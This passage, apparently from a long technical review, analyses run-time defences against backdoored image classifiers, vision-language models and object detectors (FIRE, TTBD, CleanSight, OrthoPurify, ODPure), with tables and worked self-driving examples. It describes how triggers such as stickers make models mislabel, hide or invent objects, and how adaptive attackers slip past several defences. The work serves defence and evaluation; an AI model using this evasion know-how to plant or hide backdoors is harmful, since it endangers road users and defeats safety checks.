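The best layer to correct depends on the trigger, which the defender doesn't know. FIRE therefore keeps a separate estimate for each of five layers. When a flagged picture arrives, FIRE updates the estimate at the earliest layer, makes the correction there and checks whether the model's label changes. If it does, FIRE returns the new label. Otherwise it tries the next layer, and if no correction changes the label, it returns the original.

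### An example with two numbers

In a simplified example, a layer turns each picture into two numbers. The first is high for stop signs and low for give-way signs, and the second is high when the yellow note is present. The rest of the network outputs "speed limit" if the second number is 3 or more. Otherwise, it outputs "stop" if the first number is at least 4.5 and "give way" if it is lower.

| Picture | Point | Model's answer |
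|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | (6, 1) | Stop |
| Give-way sign | (2, 1) | Give way |
| Stop sign with note | (6, 5) | Speed limit |
| Give-way sign with note | (2, 5) | Speed limit |

The note adds (0, 4) to every picture. The clean reference pictures are half stop signs and half give-way signs, so their mean is (4, 1).

Suppose the first flagged picture is the stop sign with the note. Then $b_{\text{diff}}$ is (6, 5) − (4, 1) = (2, 4). The 4 comes from the trigger, but the 2 is there only because this picture is a stop sign and the average reference picture is half a give-way sign. Subtracting $b_{\text{diff}}$ alone would move the picture to (4, 1), and the car would read "give way". If the blurred copy is at (5.6, 2), $b_{\text{aug}}$ is (0.4, 3). The mixture of the two is (1.2, 3.5), and subtracting it moves the picture to (4.8, 1.5), which the car reads as "stop" by a narrow margin.

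The second flagged picture is the give-way sign with the note, and its blurred copy is at (1.8, 2). The mean of the flagged pictures is now (4, 5), so $b_{\text{diff}}$ is (0, 4), which is exactly what the note adds. The mixture is (0.15, 3.5), so the give-way sign moves to (1.85, 1.5), well inside the right region. The same correction would move the stop sign to (5.85, 1.5), much further from the boundary than before.

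The weakness of the first correction doesn't depend on the numbers chosen here. When FIRE has seen only one flagged picture, that picture is also the mean of the flagged pictures, and it cancels out of the formula:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda\,\mu_{\text{clean}} + (1-\lambda)\,x_{\text{altered}}$$

The first answer comes from a point halfway between the average clean picture and the blurred copy. Ahlers and colleagues also tried FIRE without altered copies. The first correction then lands on the average clean picture, whatever the sign was. In one test on CIFAR-10, the model happened to give that point the attacker's label, so accuracy on the first triggered picture was zero.

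### When the defender knows the trigger

Ahlers and colleagues first checked whether a common direction exists at all. They put known triggers into 100 clean pictures, averaged the differences and subtracted the result at each of the five layers in turn. They tested seven attacks on three combinations of dataset and network, two with CIFAR-10 and one with German traffic signs, which makes 21 settings. These are recovered accuracies for the German signs, with the best layer for each trigger in the last column:

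| Trigger | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 96.4% | 94.4% | 96.5% | 96.3% | 73.6% | 96.5% |
| Blended picture | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49.6% | 41.5% | 25.7% | 95.6% |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 26.8% | 21.4% | 96.1% | 94.9% | 48.5% | 96.1% |
| Coarser colours (BPP) | 0.4% | 13.7% | 85.0% | 83.8% | 33.6% | 85.0% |
| Different for each image (input-aware) | 6.5% | 7.1% | 10.4% | 56.9% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

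Without a defence, these models classify between 0.2% and 7.1% of the triggered signs correctly, so the best figures are very good. They support the idea of a common direction even for warping, which adds no pattern to the picture. Ahlers and colleagues say that the best layer came within 1% of clean accuracy in over half of the settings, but their table shows this in only ten of the 21. One of the ten was a model with the Blind attack that had failed to train properly and classified only 57% of clean signs correctly. Twelve of the 21 came within one and a half points.

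Choosing the wrong layer ruins the result. The warping trigger has to be removed at the third layer, while the blended picture is best removed at the first. The pattern was much the same on CIFAR-10, so the best layer seems to depend more on the kind of trigger than on the dataset. But the researchers picked the best layer after seeing the true labels, which a car doesn't have.

Support is weaker for vision transformers, a different type of network that splits a picture into square patches and processes each as a separate unit, or token. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) estimated the direction in the same way, from pairs of pictures with and without a known trigger. Adding the direction to clean pictures flipped 93.7% of them to the attacker's label, on average over 33 models. Subtracting it from triggered pictures gave the true label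 for only 53.8%, ranging from 70.6% on CIFAR-10 to 39.5% on CIFAR-100.

Switching a backdoor on this way therefore seems easier than recovering the right answer. Karayalçin and colleagues didn't tune the strength of the correction or try several layers at once, so a better result may be possible. They also removed the direction at every layer by editing the model's weights. Attack success then fell from 97.7% to 6.7% and recovered accuracy rose to 64.7%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell by less than a percentage point. They stress that none of this is a defence, because it requires the trigger.

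Another reason to look for directions instead of patterns is that triggers that look quite different can lead to the same backdoor region in feature space, as Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) found in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*. They call for defences aimed at the direction.

### Learning the direction from attacks

In the realistic test, FIRE starts with 100 clean pictures and no knowledge of the trigger. Triggered pictures then arrive one at a time, and each improves the estimate for the next. Ahlers and colleagues compared FIRE with ZIP, the blur-and-restore method, which doesn't learn from what it sees. FIRE did better in nine of the 21 settings on the first triggered picture and in all 21 by the tenth. Some of the recovered accuracies were:

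| Images | Trigger | ZIP | FIRE, first input | FIRE, tenth input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Patch | 27.2% | 22.6% | 86.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Blended picture | 45.0% | 25.4% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Slight warping | 33.6% | 17.6% | 71.4% |
| German signs | Patch | 6.3% | 76.5% | 87.0% |
| German signs | Blended picture | 31.3% | 34.6% | 61.9% |
| German signs | Slight warping | 31.3% | 20.3% | 42.3% |
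| German signs | Coarser colours | 69.9% | 85.3% | 82.7% |
| German signs | Certain frequencies (FTrojan) | 67.6% | 79.2% | 76.4% |
| German signs | Different for each image | 50.4% | 71.2% | 61.9% |

FIRE recovered an average of 68.7% of triggered German signs by the tenth input, excluding the model that failed to train. When the trigger was known and the best layer was used, the average was 92.5%. The difference of about 24 points comes from having to estimate the direction and find the layer during operation.

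The rule for choosing a layer may explain much of this. FIRE accepts the first label that differs from the original, even if it is wrong. For the warping trigger, corrections at the first two layers rarely give the true label. If one of them produces another wrong label, FIRE stops before the third layer, where the correction works. That would fit the poor result for warping on German signs, although Ahlers and colleagues don't break the errors down by layer.

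In three cases on German signs, accuracy was lower on the tenth input than on the first. The drops for coarser colours and FTrojan were under three points and may be partly chance. The nine-point drop for the input-aware attack is less likely to be chance. This attack uses a different trigger for each image, so an average over earlier triggers may fit the next one poorly. The first correction doesn't use that average, because it depends only on the clean average and the altered copy of the current picture.

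The comparison with ZIP somewhat overstates FIRE's advantage. ZIP recovered only 27.2% of patched CIFAR-10 pictures in these tests, but 82.1% when Yu and colleagues tested it, which is close to FIRE's 86.2%. According to an appendix to the FIRE paper, ShrinkPad recovered more pictures than FIRE on the first input in 17 of the 21 settings, but by the tenth input it was ahead in only two.

The two methods can work together. Ahlers and colleagues used ShrinkPad to make the altered copies on CIFAR-10 and left the clean average out of the formula. The first correction then gives the same answer as ShrinkPad alone, and accuracy rose above that level for six of the seven attacks. For a car, this looks like a better starting point than the standard version as long as ShrinkPad works on the relevant signs, but ShrinkPad recovered only 4.1% on German signs with a blended trigger.

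### What the tenth attack is worth

The figures for the first input matter most for safety, because a car could crash at the first attack even if the defence works well from the tenth onwards. On CIFAR-10, these figures averaged only about 22% with the smaller network.

The rarer triggers are, the longer a car would wait for its tenth attack. The car in the earlier example reads 1,000 signs a day, with a trigger in one reading out of 100,000. It would meet a triggered sign every 100 days and reach its tenth after nearly three years. If a fleet of 1,000 such cars pooled its estimates, it would reach its tenth attack in about a day. Pooling should be possible, because cars with identical weights share the same backdoor direction. But someone who could set off the detector at will might then feed misleading pictures into the estimate for every car. Ahlers and colleagues tested neither pooling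 nor this kind of interference.

Video doesn't solve the problem either, because a car might photograph the same stop sign ten times in a second, and those pictures would be almost the same point in feature space. In the two-number example, the mean of the flagged pictures would stay near (6, 5), and $b_{\text{diff}}$ would keep its unwanted 2. The estimate improves only when the trigger appears on different kinds of sign, whose differences then average out. If an attacker put stickers only on stop signs, the estimate wouldn't improve much, however many cars passed. The test streams presumably contained a mixture of classes, as the datasets do.

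A company could avoid the weak start if it reconstructed the trigger before the car left the factory. It could then add the trigger to its own clean pictures and compute the direction from pairs of clean and triggered pictures, as in the tests with known triggers. But Chen and colleagues found that reconstruction works only for some triggers.

FIRE also works only on pictures that a separate detector has flagged, and Ahlers and colleagues suggest using one such as SCALE-UP. When the detector misses a trigger, the model still gives the attacker's label. If a detector caught 90% of patched German signs and FIRE recovered 87% of those, the car would read about 78% of the patched signs correctly. On whole scenes, where SCALE-UP did no better than chance, FIRE would rarely run on the right pictures.

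False alarms could do more harm with FIRE than with most methods, because FIRE tries one layer after another until the label changes. A clean sign flagged by mistake probably had the right label already, so changing it would probably introduce an error. Ahlers and colleagues examine in an appendix how false alarms affect FIRE's accuracy on triggered pictures, but they don't report what FIRE does to clean signs.

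However, FIRE doesn't need the model's gradients or many clean pictures. For most attacks, its accuracy levelled off with about ten. Unlike BDMAE, it also works on triggers that cover the whole image.

Ahlers and colleagues report no test against an attacker who trains the backdoor to evade FIRE. Such an attacker could try to make the trigger shift the model's internal representations of different pictures in different directions, or train the backdoor to survive blurring so that the altered copies reveal less. The input-aware attack already does something like the first, and it was the hardest of the seven attacks to correct on German traffic signs when the trigger was known.

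### Pruning the model during operation

An earlier method, TTBD, also learns from triggered pictures that arrive during operation, but it uses them to change the model (Guan, Liang and He, *Backdoor Defense via Test-Time Detecting and Repairing*, CVPR 2024). It takes a batch of 100 unlabelled pictures, a few of which carry a trigger, finds the suspicious ones and removes the neurons that seem to be involved in the backdoor.

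To find triggered pictures, TTBD takes each picture in a batch, temporarily switches off neurons that the picture activates strongly, and counts how many labels in the batch change. If the picture carries a trigger, some of those neurons probably belong to the backdoor. Switching them off also changes the labels of the other triggered pictures, so the count is higher. TTBD treats the six pictures with the highest counts as triggered.

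Strong activation alone is a poor guide to which neurons to remove for good, because many useful neurons are also highly active. TTBD uses the Shapley value, a concept from game theory that divides the credit for a result among the players. Here the players are neurons:

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[V(S_\pi^i \cup \{i\}) - V(S_\pi^i)\right]$$

TTBD removes the neurons one at a time in a random order $\pi$. $S_\pi^i$ is the set of neurons left after neuron $i$ is removed, and $V$ measures how well the network performs. The Shapley value of neuron $i$ is the average drop in $V$ when it is removed, taken over many such orders. TTBD uses 40. It calculates the values twice, first with attack success on the suspicious pictures as $V$, then with accuracy on the whole batch, using the model's own labels because the true ones are unknown. For accuracy, it ignores the sign of each change so that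 gains and losses don't cancel out. Finally, it removes the neurons that matter a lot to the attack and little to accuracy.

With ten triggered pictures in a batch of 100, the results were good:

| Dataset and network | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreAct-ResNet18 | 88.2% | 2.3% | 92.3% | 89.7% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 85.4% | 2.6% | 89.9% | 87.6% |
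| CIFAR-10, DenseNet161 | 88.3% | 3.5% | 83.7% | 80.0% |
| CIFAR-100, PreAct-ResNet18 | 91.5% | 1.9% | 67.8% | 65.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet, PreAct-ResNet18 | 99.0% | 2.1% | 54.3% | 50.1% |

Guan and colleagues don't report recovered accuracy, and they included no traffic signs.

TTBD depends on picking the right pictures. When Guan and colleagues replaced the detected pictures with random ones, the attack still succeeded 65.2% of the time, and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 83.7%. With an older detector, TTBD worked on PreAct-ResNet18 but left attack success at 65.6% on VGG19.

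Rare triggers are therefore a problem. Guan and colleagues tested a version of TTBD for attacks in which only 1% of pictures carry a trigger. It combines 20 batches and two detectors, and it reduced attack success to 5.7% but also lowered clean accuracy to 84.5%. A car might meet far fewer triggers than that. If one picture in 100,000 carried a trigger, only about one in 50 collections of 2,000 pictures would contain one. In the other collections, TTBD would still select the most suspicious pictures, all of them clean, and could damage a model that was classifying signs correctly. It would need a separate alarm to determine when it runs.

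Guan and colleagues argue for repairing the model rather than treating each picture, because treating pictures slows every answer. That is a fair point once the repair has worked, but a car that prunes its own network on the road is running an untested model, and a mistake affects every later picture. FIRE's corrections last for one picture, although a bad estimate can carry over to the next. It would be safer for a company using TTBD to collect the flagged pictures from its fleet, prune the model centrally and test it before sending it out.

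### Attention stealing in vision-language models

Some newer systems replace the classifier with a vision-language model, which answers written questions about pictures. A visual encoder turns the picture into tokens, an adapter translates these into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. Companies often customise a public model by training only the adapter, and an attacker who controls that training can add a backdoor.

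*Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, from March 2026, describes CleanSight, a defence for such models that acts on attention. For each word the model produces, its attention heads assign weights to all the tokens it has received, and tokens with larger weights have more influence. In the middle layers, where the model combines picture and text, image tokens normally get much less attention than the question does. When the picture contains a trigger, this reverses, and the tokens that cover the trigger draw attention away from the question. CleanSight's designers call this attention stealing.

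They also tested whether this shift causes the attack or merely accompanies it. When they spread the attention evenly over the image tokens, the backdoor stopped working, although the whole trigger was still in the picture. Strong changes to the pixels hardly weakened the attack.

CleanSight measures attention stealing with a ratio. For head $h$ in layer $\ell$, let $\alpha_j^{\ell,h}$ be the attention that the head gives to token $j$:

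$$S^{\ell,h} = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{image}} \alpha_j^{\ell,h}}{\sum_{j \in \text{question}} \alpha_j^{\ell,h}}$$

If a head gives 10% of its attention to the image and 40% to the question, the image-to-question ratio is 0.25. The rest goes to other text, such as the model's standing instructions. If a trigger changes the shares to 45% and 15%, the ratio rises to 3.

CleanSight collects the ratios of all heads in three neighbouring layers into one list $s$. From 200 clean examples, it knows the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each ratio, and it calculates how far the current list is from normal:

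$$d(s) = \left\| \frac{s-\mu}{\sigma} \right\|_2$$

It flags a picture if this distance is greater than it is for 99% of the clean examples. In a flagged picture, it marks every image token that receives more than 0.0001 of any head's attention and reduces the attention to those tokens to almost zero in all later layers.

That threshold is very low. LLaVA-1.5, the main model in the tests, divides a picture into 576 tokens. If a head spread 10% of its attention evenly over them, each would get about 0.00017 and CleanSight would prune them all. The model can probably still answer because, as CleanSight's designers suggest, earlier layers have passed on much of the clean tokens' content.

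### How well CleanSight works

The tests used six attacks, most of which made the model answer "You have been hacked lol" to any question about a triggered picture. On VQAv2, a large set of questions about everyday photographs, the attack success rates included:

| Defence | Patch | Blended picture | Slight warping | TrojVLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SampDetox | 94.5% | 98.8% | 95.3% | 98.4% |
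| BDMAE | 88.3% | 100% | 99.2% | 80.9% |
| ZIP | 80.5% | 84.8% | 7.0% | 85.9% |
| CleanSight | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3.1% |

TrojVLM, an attack designed for these models, inserts the attacker's phrase into an otherwise sensible answer, so it probably needs to shift attention less.

Methods that clean the pixels did badly here, except for ZIP against warping. They did somewhat better on captioning, where a patch attack still succeeded 27.0% of the time after BDMAE and 34.3% after ZIP. BDMAE was at a disadvantage because the CleanSight comparison used only the half of it that compares images and left out the half that checks for changes in the model's label, but the difference is too large for that alone to explain. CleanSight also kept attack success at or near zero on several other models, including four sizes of Qwen3-VL.

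CleanSight hardly changed the score on clean pictures. On VQAv2, which scores answers by how well they match those people gave, the model with the patch backdoor scored 62.89 without a defence and 62.63 with CleanSight. When CleanSight pruned every input instead of only the flagged ones, the score fell to 52.47. For the model with the blended trigger, it fell from 68.36 to 53.91. CleanSight therefore relies on a detector almost as much as FIRE does but, unlike FIRE, includes one. In the tests with standard attacks, the detector wrongly flagged between 2% and 5% of clean pictures. That rate is tolerable if a false alarm makes an answer slightly worse rather than stopping the car.

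CleanSight's main results don't include the model's accuracy on triggered pictures. In a separate test with a perfect detector and a pruning threshold of 0.001, the model's score on triggered pictures was nearly the same as on clean ones. The score was slightly worse at 0.0001, the threshold used in the main tests.

An appendix covers three attackers who know how CleanSight works. The first trains the backdoor to keep the attention ratio low, the second to keep the whole distance $d(s)$ within the normal range, and the third to spread attention evenly over the image so that no token stands out. The highest attack success rate against CleanSight was 7.4%, for the first attacker using ISSBA's hidden codes. The detector missed about 7% of the triggered pictures in that test, so nearly all the successful attacks were probably ones it missed. Keeping $d(s)$ within the normal range weakened ISSBA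 so much that it worked only 52.7% of the time even without any defence.

The CleanSight paper concludes that a backdoor has to redirect attention and can't hide this without ceasing to work. The results fit that view, but no attacker in these tests tried to evade the detector and the pruning at once. The attackers also kept the conspicuous target phrase. Someone who wanted to cause a crash would prefer an ordinary answer, such as "the light is green", which might require a smaller shift in attention. None of the tests involved driving, although other researchers have built backdoors into vision-language models that drive.

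### Removing the direction from the weights

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with the CleanSight paper, retested CleanSight on the COCO captioning task using its official code. CleanSight still stopped the patch attack completely, but TrojVLM succeeded 11.7% of the time. The original paper had reported 0% for the same attack, task and base model, so the result seems to depend on how the attacker trains the backdoor. CleanSight also made each answer take 50% longer. Against PurMM, another recent run-time defence, TrojVLM succeeded 50.0% of the time.

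The October 2026 study proposes OrthoPurify, which applies the idea of a backdoor direction to the weights. Training an adapter changes its weights, and the change can be split into a few main directions. The study compares these directions in a backdoored adapter with those in a clean one. Most are less than 30 degrees from their clean counterparts, but at least one is more than 70 degrees away. Removing such directions reduced attack success to zero.

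The defender usually has no clean adapter for comparison. OrthoPurify makes a rough one by training the original public adapter for eight steps on 64 clean examples, which is enough to show the main directions. It then removes every direction in the suspect adapter that differs by more than 50 degrees. If $\Delta W$ is the change that training made to the suspect weights $W$, and the columns of $D$ are the suspicious directions, the repaired weights are

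$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \Delta W D D^{\top}$$

The procedure took under a minute, and in the main tests attack success was 0% for all six attacks on both models and both tasks. It adds no overhead at run time and needs no detector.

An attacker who trains the adapter to stay close to the clean directions can get past OrthoPurify's standard setting, with success rates above 91%. Lowering the threshold to 20 degrees let OrthoPurify stop this attack too, but the defender would have to know to lower it. The repair also reduced the question-answering score of one model without a backdoor from 71.0 to 66.9.

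A company that can edit the adapter and has the original public weights would probably do better to try OrthoPurify before the car goes on the road than to rely on CleanSight alone. It can also use both, and CleanSight could still catch a backdoor that OrthoPurify missed. Neither method can be used on a supplier's sealed module.

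## Keeping an object detector working

Nearly all the tests so far had the model classify images of a single object. A car's camera captures a whole street, and an object detector has to find the stop sign before the car can stop for it. The detector has to keep finding the cyclist and the parked van while a defence removes the trigger from the sign. A backdoor can also make a detector miss an object or report one that isn't there.

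### Boxes, overlap and mAP

A detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the two common designs. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that might contain an object and then classifies each one, while YOLO predicts boxes and classes in a single pass. Both produce far more candidate boxes than there are objects and then discard the near-duplicates.

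A box counts as correct if its class is right and it overlaps the real object closely enough. The usual measure of overlap between two boxes $a$ and $b$ is intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the area they cover together:

$$\text{IoU}(a,b) = \frac{|a \cap b|}{|a \cup b|}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how closely a predicted box matches the labelled one. Identical boxes score 1, boxes that don't touch score 0, and researchers usually require at least 0.5 to count a detection as correct. As the detector accepts less confident boxes, it finds more of the real objects but also makes more mistakes. Average precision (AP) summarises this trade-off for one class, and mean average precision (mAP) averages AP over all classes.

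Abbasi and colleagues point out that defences built for classifiers don't automatically work for object detectors. Februus, for example, needs a prediction to trace back to the image, so it has nothing to trace when a pedestrian is missing from the output. BDMAE's random masks would hide many objects in a street scene, so the output would change with or without a trigger. Methods that clean the whole image can blur the edges a detector needs to place its boxes.

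### Mislabelled, vanished and invented objects

Chan and colleagues built each kind of backdoor by putting a trigger into some of the training pictures and changing the list of boxes that the detector had to learn:

| Attack | Change to the training boxes | Possible effect on a car |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelling | The triggered object gets the attacker's class | It takes a stop sign for a speed limit |
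| Disappearance | The triggered object's box is missing | It drives into a pedestrian |
| Generation | A new box surrounds the trigger | It brakes on a motorway for a person who isn't there |

Generation was the easiest attack to implant. Between 95% and 98% of the triggers produced a false person, with an average confidence above 0.95. Disappearance worked for only 55% to 80% of the people targeted. Chan and colleagues explain that a detector can produce a false object by memorising the trigger, but to hide a real one it has to learn to cancel out the person's own features. The trigger hid fewer than 5% of people from detectors without a backdoor, so it wasn't simply covering them up.

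*BadDet+* (Dunnett and colleagues, 2026) describes a stronger disappearance attack, which adds a training penalty that grows when the detector confidently recognises a triggered object. On COCO, a large set of everyday photographs with 80 classes of object, the trigger hid 97% to 98% of objects from three detectors. On photographs of real traffic signs with a physical trigger, it hid 60% to 85%, depending on the detector. The attacker has to control the training, as a contractor would, because poisoned pictures alone proved unreliable.

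Wang and colleagues describe an attack called Detector Collapse, in which one trigger can make the detector mislabel objects, miss them and detect objects that aren't there, all across the scene at once. The ODSCAN scanner misses this attack because it has no particular victim class and works from any position.

### What the scores miss

A high mAP can hide a missing pedestrian. In one of Chan and colleagues' tests on COCO, with Faster R-CNN, the trigger hid 80.0% of the people it was placed on. The AP for people fell from 56.8% to 11.2%. But people are only one class of 80, so this loss lowers the mean by just

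$$\frac{56.8 - 11.2}{80} \approx 0.6 \text{ points}$$

The measured mAP was 36.1%, compared with 36.9% on clean pictures. For disappearance, the attack success rate is therefore the figure to look at.

A low mAP can also have causes other than missed objects. *BadDet+* retested an older disappearance attack that had reduced one detector's mAP on triggered pictures to 4.9%, and found that only 28.7% of the objects had vanished. Duplicate and badly placed boxes had lowered the score.

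For mislabelling, the attack success rate has a different weakness, which is that an attack still counts as successful if the detector draws two boxes around the same sign, one labelled "speed limit" and one labelled "stop". With Chan and colleagues' mislabelling attack on Faster R-CNN, the attacker's label appeared on 99.5% of triggered COCO objects, but 44.7% also kept their true label. *BadDet+* calls the second figure the true detection rate. It's the closest equivalent of recovered accuracy for a detector, although a car that receives both labels still has to choose between them.

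### How ODPure works

Zeng and colleagues published ODPure in September 2026 and describe it as the first method that cleans images for a backdoored detector. It is a black-box defence that processes every image and needs no clean images from the task or knowledge of the trigger.

Zeng and colleagues noticed that triggers react very unevenly to damage. On COCO, a disappearance attack against YOLO succeeded 99.9% of the time. Moderate defocus blur reduced that to 34.5%, while a change of contrast left it almost the same. Real objects suffered to a similar degree from most kinds of damage. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which kind will break it, so ODPure tries many:

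1. It damages the picture in 15 ways, each at three strengths, which gives 45 versions. The methods include random noise, several kinds of blur, artificial snow and fog, and JPEG compression.
2. It restores each version with DiffBIR, a public restoration model. One part of DiffBIR recovers the rough layout, and a diffusion model then adds sharp detail.
3. It runs the backdoored detector on all 45 restored versions and collects the boxes.
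4. It groups boxes of the same class that lie close together.
5. It keeps the most confident box from each group and drops every box that belongs to none.

The grouping depends on a distance between two boxes $a$ and $b$:

$$D(a,b) = d_1 + d_2, \qquad d_1 = 1 - \text{IoU}(a,b), \qquad d_2 = \sqrt{\frac{(\Delta x)^2 + (\Delta y)^2}{2}}$$

Here $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the horizontal and vertical distances between the boxes' centres, as fractions of the picture's width and height. Both $d_1$ and $d_2$ lie between 0 and 1.

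A standard clustering algorithm, DBSCAN, then finds each box that has at least ten boxes, including itself, within a distance of 0.5, and joins overlapping neighbourhoods into one group. Two boxes can be that close only if their IoU is at least 0.5. A detector normally draws one box per object in each version, so an object has to be detected in about ten of the 45 versions (22%), well short of a majority.

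### A real pedestrian and an invented one

For example, a camera picture 1,000 pixels wide might show a real pedestrian by the road and, further along, a lamp post with a sticker that makes the detector mark a second, false "person".

In one restored version, the box around the real pedestrian is 50 pixels wide and 100 high. In another, it has the same size but sits 5 pixels further right. The boxes share 45 × 100 = 4,500 square pixels and together cover 5,500, so their IoU is 0.82 and $d_1$ is 0.18. Their centres are 0.5% of the picture's width apart, which makes $d_2$ about 0.004. The total distance is roughly 0.19, well within the limit of 0.5. (A shift of 20 pixels would give 0.59, so those two boxes could only join the same group through others in between.)

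Suppose the detector finds the real pedestrian in 38 versions, with boxes that differ this little. The boxes form one group, and ODPure keeps the one with the highest confidence score. The sticker survives the damage and restoration in only six versions, producing six false boxes. Even if these coincide exactly, each has only six boxes close enough to count, including itself, so ODPure drops them. The pedestrian's boxes don't add to that count, because boxes that don't touch are at least 1 apart.

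The result would change if the sticker survived more often, or if it were on the pedestrian's coat and hid that person:

| Situation | Versions with a "person" box | ODPure's output |
|---|---|---|
| Real pedestrian, no trigger | 38 | Person |
| Invented person, trigger works in 6 versions | 6 | Nothing |
| Invented person, trigger works in 12 versions | 12 | False person |
| Hidden pedestrian, trigger fails in 12 versions | 12 | Person |
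| Hidden pedestrian, trigger fails in 7 versions | 7 | Nothing |

In the last row, the detector saw the pedestrian seven times, and ODPure discarded all seven boxes as noise.

### Results on VOC and COCO

Zeng and colleagues tested YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN on COCO and on Pascal VOC. The trigger was a half-transparent chessboard pattern, added digitally, and the attacker's class was always "person". The two middle columns give mAP on triggered pictures and the last two give the attack success rate:

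| Attack | Pictures and detector | Clean mAP | mAP, no defence | mAP, ODPure | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, ODPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelling | VOC, YOLO | 76.4% | 8.2% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 2.0% |
| Mislabelling | VOC, Faster R-CNN | 79.3% | 44.9% | 78.1% | 94.6% | 17.4% |
| Mislabelling | COCO, YOLO | 52.8% | 0.4% | 52.0% | 94.6% | 1.5% |
| Mislabelling | COCO, Faster R-CNN | 49.7% | 6.3% | 47.0% | 91.9% | 16.3% |
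| Disappearance | VOC, YOLO | 72.0% | 71.6% | 76.7% | 96.5% | 20.8% |
| Disappearance | VOC, Faster R-CNN | 77.6% | 76.4% | 75.4% | 69.3% | 18.9% |
| Disappearance | COCO, YOLO | 54.0% | 52.4% | 54.1% | 99.9% | 25.4% |
| Disappearance | COCO, Faster R-CNN | 50.9% | 50.3% | 51.4% | 81.7% | 28.0% |
| Generation | VOC, YOLO | 80.4% | 78.0% | 82.2% | 65.1% | 0.0% |
| Generation | VOC, Faster R-CNN | 83.2% | 81.2% | 80.9% | 98.4% | 0.0% |
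| Generation | COCO, YOLO | 53.0% | 52.8% | 54.4% | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| Generation | COCO, Faster R-CNN | 48.9% | 49.1% | 49.5% | 95.4% | 0.0% |

YOLO recovers almost completely from mislabelling. The table has no separate figure for clean pictures with ODPure switched on, but the scores on triggered pictures suggest that the cleaning does little harm, and some even exceed the clean scores. Pooling the versions probably matters more than the sharpening that Zeng and colleagues attribute to the restoration model. On VOC with the disappearance attack, a single blurred and restored version raised mAP by 1.2 points, and all 45 together raised it by 5.1.

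Disappearance attacks matter most for a vehicle, and between 19% and 28% of them still succeeded. A car could therefore miss roughly one triggered pedestrian in four, and nothing in the output would show that anyone was missing. ODPure also takes about 15 seconds per picture, which is far too slow for driving.

Zeng and colleagues compared ODPure with ZIP, which Shi and colleagues designed for classifiers, in only one setting, a mislabelling attack on YOLO with COCO. ZIP reduced attack success to 2.8%, nearly as low as ODPure's 1.5%, but its mAP was only 30.6%, compared with 52.0% for ODPure. Zeng and colleagues present ZIP's mAP as a fall from 52.8%, the score on clean pictures. Without a defence, the score on triggered pictures was 0.4%, so ZIP recovered more than half of the detector's normal performance. Its fixed blur probably destroys edges that the detector needs. Li and colleagues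 similarly blame ZIP's failures on treating every trigger the same way.

Lighter cleaning doesn't solve the problem either. *BadDet+* tested JPEG compression alone against its own attacks. At the setting that worked best against mislabelling, more than 60% of attacks still succeeded and fewer than 45% of the triggered objects kept their true label.

### Realistic stickers and plain patches

Zeng and colleagues also tried two triggers meant to be difficult for ODPure. One was a Poké Ball, the red and white ball from Pokémon, which the restoration model might mistake for a real object and redraw. The other was a plain white square. These are the ranges of attack success that remained across the four combinations of pictures and detector:

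| Trigger | Mislabelling | Disappearance | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard | 1.5–17.4% | 18.9–28.0% | 0.0% |
| Poké Ball | 19.8–46.0% | 17.8–35.1% | 6.7–29.2% |
| White square | 52.9–72.6% | 24.4–56.4% | 37.0–57.0% |

The white square has no fine texture for noise or blur to destroy, and the restoration model may treat what is left of it as part of the scene. The main text of the ODPure paper gives a reduction of over 60% against this trigger, but the detailed results show reductions of 22% to 56%. This is a serious weakness because plain patches, such as the yellow Post-it on the stop sign, are easy to make.

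These results also show that mAP is a poor measure of whether a detector misses people. With the white square on COCO and YOLO, ODPure's mAP under the disappearance attack was 53.1%, one point below the clean score, but 56.4% of the attacks still succeeded. Under the mislabelling attack, mAP recovered from 4.5% to 44.6%, but 62.3% of attacks succeeded. ODPure groups each class separately, so an object labelled "car" in 25 versions and "person" in 20 can end up with both labels. This may explain why mAP and the attack success rate are both high here.

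Zeng and colleagues changed only the trigger's appearance in the attacks they call adaptive. They didn't test a backdoor trained to survive the 15 kinds of damage, the way PhysicalBA was trained to survive shrinking.

### Why voting helps less with missing people

Voting can delete a box that appears in only a few versions of the picture, but it can't add one that is missing from all of them. To remove an invented person, ODPure only has to stop the trigger from working, and it can damage that part of the picture to any degree because no real person is there. To restore a hidden pedestrian, it has to stop the trigger from working while keeping the person recognisable.

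The threshold of ten boxes partly offsets this. A hidden pedestrian reappears if the trigger fails in ten versions, whereas an invented one disappears only if the trigger fails in at least 36. The perfect results against invented people therefore mean that the chessboard rarely survived in as many as ten versions. Its smaller size may have helped the defence, since it was 15 pixels wide in those tests and 29 in the others. When the triggers were the same size, the defence was not always better against generation attacks. With the Poké Ball, an average of 16% of generation attacks and 25% of disappearance attacks survived, but with the white square the averages were 49% and 41%.

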